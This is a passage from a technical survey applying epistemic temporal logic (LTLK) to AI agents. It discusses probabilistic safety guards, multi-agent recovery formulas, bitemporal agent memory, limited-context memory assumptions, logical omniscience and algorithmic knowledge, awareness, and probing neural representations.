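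Expert knowledge can fill some of the gaps. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) learns a Markov chain, an automaton with a probability on each transition, from an agent's recorded behaviour. Experts choose the facts that define its states. In a household example, 31 of the 184 recorded steps from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", so the probability of that transition is about 17 percent. Sparse data can make reachable states look unreachable, so *ProbGuard* adds a small constant to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible.

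ProbGuard uses the chain to predict danger, and its warnings reduced unsafe behaviour in household tasks by 65 percent. A check of knowledge would depend only on which transitions have zero probability, because K_a φ requires φ to be true on every possible trace, however unlikely. After the correction, the chain includes every transition on the experts' list. If that list is complete, the chain omits no real sequence of states, so claims of knowledge are sound regardless of the size of the log.

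*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds the chain without logs, using the probabilities the network assigns to each next symbol. It then prunes the chain using a threshold. In a knowledge check, each pruned continuation would be a missing trace unless the chain kept a state for "anything else". *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) adds statistical tests to detect when a chain fitted to agent logs is a poor abstraction. One of them tests the chain's order, which is the number of earlier steps the next step depends on.

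### Agents that recover their knowledge after a change

Alshammari and Bennis (2026), in *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems*, use knowledge and time to define resilience in networks of communicating devices. Suppose a fact φ₁ stops being true and another fact φ₂ becomes true in its place, for example because a radio channel fails. Let E φ mean that every agent knows φ. Evaluated at the moment of the change, the formula for resilience is

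(¬E φ₂) U≤α (G<β E φ₂)

The first formula requires all agents to know the new fact within α steps of the change and then keep this knowledge for at least β steps. A second formula of the same form requires that the agents also return to acting optimally. Alshammari and Bennis prove that any violation of either formula shows up within a fixed number of steps after the change, which is α + β for the first formula. They point out that bounded model checkers and simple runtime monitors could therefore check these requirements.

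The experiments simulate this recovery. Agents repeatedly choose among 16 actions with noisy rewards, and after 1,400 of 2,500 steps a different action becomes the best one. When an agent's predictions fail often enough, it gathers evidence, settles on a new hypothesis and tells the others. Ten agents in a ring recovered in 160 steps, compared with 600 for a standard method in which agents only share reward statistics. A variant in which agents communicate only when their beliefs change took 400 steps but sent 20 messages instead of about 50,000. With 300 agents, this variant took 950 steps, longer than the standard method's 650, because news had to travel around the ring.

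The simulated agents are simple learning algorithms, not language models, and their "knowledge" can be false. Alshammari and Bennis use "knowledge" and "belief" interchangeably. In one of their examples, agent 2 tells agent 1 that a cell is white. The cell then turns black, but agent 1 still "knows" that it is white until the next message arrives. LTLK rules this out because an agent can know only what is true. An LTLK model of the example would include traces on which the cell changes colour, so agent 1 would know only that the cell had been white. The simulated agents can also reconsider a possibility they had ruled out, which never happens under perfect recall. The simulations therefore support the recovery algorithm, but the formulas still need to be checked under the LTLK definition of knowledge.

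### Memory with two kinds of time

An agent that works for weeks stores facts that may change or turn out to be wrong, so several designs from 2026 record two times for each fact. *Valid time* is when the fact was true in the world, and *record time* is when the memory contained it. Suppose a customer moves house on day 3, the agent sends a parcel to the old address on day 4, and the agent's memory records the move on day 5. An investigator can look up the customer's address for day 4 using the memory as it was on day 4, which gives the old address, or as it was on day 6, which gives the new one. This shows that the agent acted on outdated information rather than ignoring something in its memory.

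An LTLK formula can express the same distinction. The step at which K_a is evaluated corresponds to record time, and the operators Y and X inside K_a move to the valid time. If each step is one day and the agent learns on day 5 that the customer moved on day 3, then K_a Y Y moved is true at step 5 and K_a Y moved is false at step 4.

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, combines such a memory with an observational semantics for knowledge. Each agent in a network observes the values that arrive on its input connections, and it knows φ if φ is true in every network state that produces those values. Banu then adds the two times to the knowledge operator, so that it refers to what the agent had recorded by one time about another time.

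The memory is simpler than this operator. It returns the stored facts whose valid and record periods include the two requested times, and it draws no conclusions from them. A stored fact can be false, like the old address on day 4, so storing it does not make it knowledge in the LTLK sense. Banu's program corrects a fact by closing the old entry and adding a new one, so the memory's history is permanent. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) describes a store that works the same way and never physically removes an old version. An auditor who reads the whole store can therefore determine what it contained at any earlier time.

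*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that with this approach, storage only grows and queries become more complex. It describes a simple preference for recent memories as sufficient for most short-lived agents.

Banu demonstrates the memory in worked examples. In one, a later stage of a business workflow corrects an assumption from the research stage, and the program can still reconstruct what the earlier stages relied on. His benchmark results concern other components, such as one that repairs malformed output. According to *Time and Space* (2026), an earlier memory with two times was evaluated mainly on benchmarks of conversational memory. These benchmarks measure how often an agent recalls the right fact. A requirement such as G(send → K_a current_address) is much stricter because it must hold on every trace.

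Wetzk (2026), in *Epi-Logic*, proposes a monitor that checks whether an agent's whole way of interpreting its task still applies, for example after a change in the law. The proposal is purely conceptual, with eight hypotheses for others to test. One condition is that the monitor has at least one source of information that the agent neither produces nor passes on. LTLK gives a reason for this condition. If a monitor can compute all its observations from the agent's, any two traces that look the same to the agent also look the same to the monitor, so the monitor never knows anything about the world that the agent does not.

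### A limited context as a choice of memory

A language model chooses its next action based on its context, the text it receives as input. The right memory assumption depends on what the surrounding program puts into that context.

| Contents of the context | Closest memory assumption | What the agent can lose |
|---|---|---|
| the whole history, with times | synchronous perfect recall | nothing it has observed |
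| the whole history, without times | asynchronous perfect recall | how long things lasted |
| the most recent messages | window | any fact that has left the window |
| a summary and the latest message | finite-state memory | whatever the summary omits |

In the second row, the agent may not notice that time has passed between two messages. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested language-model agents in conversations during which time passes and found that their decisions about using tools did not match people's sense of elapsed time. For example, an agent that checked a share price an hour ago may treat that price as current. Adding a timestamp to every message makes elapsed time observable, but the language model may still ignore it.

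In the last two rows, knowledge of the past is no longer permanent. Suppose that at step 1 the user either forbids the agent to delete files or doesn't, and all later observations are the same either way. With a window of 10 observations, the agent no longer knows at step 11 which happened. A monitor with such a memory can also go from the verdict "false" back to "unknown". The formula for detection within D steps, G(e → F≤D K_a P e), no longer guarantees that the agent knows about the error D steps later, because the agent may have found out and forgotten by then. If the agent has to act at that point, the requirement should be G(e → X^D K_a P e).

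A summary can preserve a fact in a single sentence, such as "the user has forbidden deletions". Whether the sentence gives the agent knowledge depends on which mistakes the summariser can make. If the summariser sometimes omits the prohibition but never invents one, an agent that reads the sentence knows that deletions are forbidden, but an agent that doesn't find it can't conclude that they are allowed. If the summariser can also invent a prohibition, even an agent that reads the sentence doesn't know whether deletions are forbidden. The model should therefore include a transition for every summary the summariser might write, with the summary as a visible part of the letter. Observational semantics on this larger model then describes what the agent knows.

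Repeated summarising makes omissions more likely. Wetzk cites this loss of detail as an example of how an agent's own software can invalidate its assumptions. Handing a task to another agent can lose detail in a single step. Banu shows that the receiver can never have more information about an earlier result than the sender had, and has less if the message omits something relevant.

Many agents also keep a complete log outside the context and search it when needed. The program as a whole then has perfect recall, but the language model receives only what the search returns. When a requirement says the agent must act on a fact, the designer should count only the context as what the agent knows, but for a secrecy requirement the designer should count the whole log, since someone may read it.

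### Knowing more than anyone can work out

The most common philosophical objection to K_a is that it makes agents logically omniscient. Under this definition, an agent knows everything that follows from its observations, even what it could never work out. Suppose a system picks two large prime numbers and publishes their product. Only one pair of primes has this product, so the primes are the same on every trace with the same observations. Anyone who sees the product therefore counts as knowing the primes, and G ¬K_a secret is false even if the observer has no practical way to find them. Many encryption systems rely on the difficulty of factoring such products.

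A language model can fail to infer what its information implies, even when the inference requires no hard mathematics. In LTLK, remembering more never makes an agent less able to rule out a possibility. But *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) reports that a language-model agent did better with a short selection of retrieved memories than with its full history.

One reply is that K_a describes an upper limit on what agent a could infer. If a does not know φ, no algorithm that uses only a's observations can reliably establish φ. So if a detection formula is false, no diagnoser can satisfy it, even a trained one, and if a secrecy formula is true, no observer can ever be certain of the secret, however much computing power it has. Positive results are weaker because they show only that the information is available, and someone still has to build a monitor that uses it. The same is true when explainability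 is defined as knowledge of counterfactuals. If a system meets Finkbeiner and Siber's requirement, a rejected applicant could work out what would have helped, but may not have done so.

Algorithmic knowledge, which Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994, takes computation into account. Each agent has an algorithm that takes a formula and the agent's local state and returns "yes", "no" or "don't know". The agent algorithmically knows φ if the algorithm returns "yes" for φ. The algorithm may return "yes" for φ and for φ → ψ but "don't know" for ψ, so the agent need not know the consequences of what it knows.

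Algorithmic knowledge can be wrong, because nothing in the definition prevents a false "yes". But if the algorithm outputs "yes" only when φ is true, algorithmic knowledge implies knowledge in the LTLK sense. The answer depends only on the local state, so if it is "yes" at one point, it is "yes" at every point a cannot tell apart from that one, and φ is true at all of them. One can check this for a particular monitor by adding its answer to the model as a proposition yes. G(yes → φ) means that the monitor's "yes" is always correct, and G(K_a φ → yes) means that it outputs "yes" whenever the local state is enough to establish φ. A language model asked whether φ is true is also an algorithm of this kind, but it rarely comes with a guarantee that the first formula holds.

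Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern introduced awareness in the 1980s as a different way to limit what agents know. At each point, every agent has a set of formulas it is aware of, and it explicitly knows φ if it is aware of φ and K_a φ is true. For example, a monitor whose designers considered only 13 faults is not aware of any formula about a fourteenth. Anything an agent explicitly knows is true, because K_a φ implies φ.

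Awareness removes only part of the idealisation. If awareness of a formula includes awareness of its parts, an agent that explicitly knows φ and φ → ψ still explicitly knows ψ. Awareness is therefore better suited to modelling agents that lack a concept than agents that lack the time to think. Awareness is easy to check, since a proposition can mark the points where the agent is aware of φ, but the designer has to supply the awareness sets because the logic does not determine them.

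### Knowledge and internal representation

None of these definitions measures what a neural network represents internally. Researchers often investigate this with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the network's internal activations. Wetzk cites experiments by Elbadry and colleagues in which outdated knowledge left a different trace in a model's internal representations than error or uncertainty did.

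If a network's activations depend only on what it has observed, counting any random choices as observations, then a probe that predicts φ correctly at every point of every possible trace shows that the network knows whether φ is true in the LTLK sense (K_a φ or K_a ¬φ). Points with the same observations produce the same activations and the same prediction, so φ must have the same truth value at all of them. The network can also know whether φ is true in this sense when no probe could recover the answer, because the observations may settle φ even though the network discards the relevant information. A probe that is right 95 percent of the time doesn't establish whether the network has this knowledge, since the mistakes may come from the probe, from the network or from observations that do not settle φ.

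Under observational semantics, a designer can treat the network's activations as the agent's observation. K_a φ then means that φ is true at every possible point with the same activations. This definition excludes information that the network has discarded, but it does not show that the network uses the information that remains. Testing that requires an experiment, such as changing the activations and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes.
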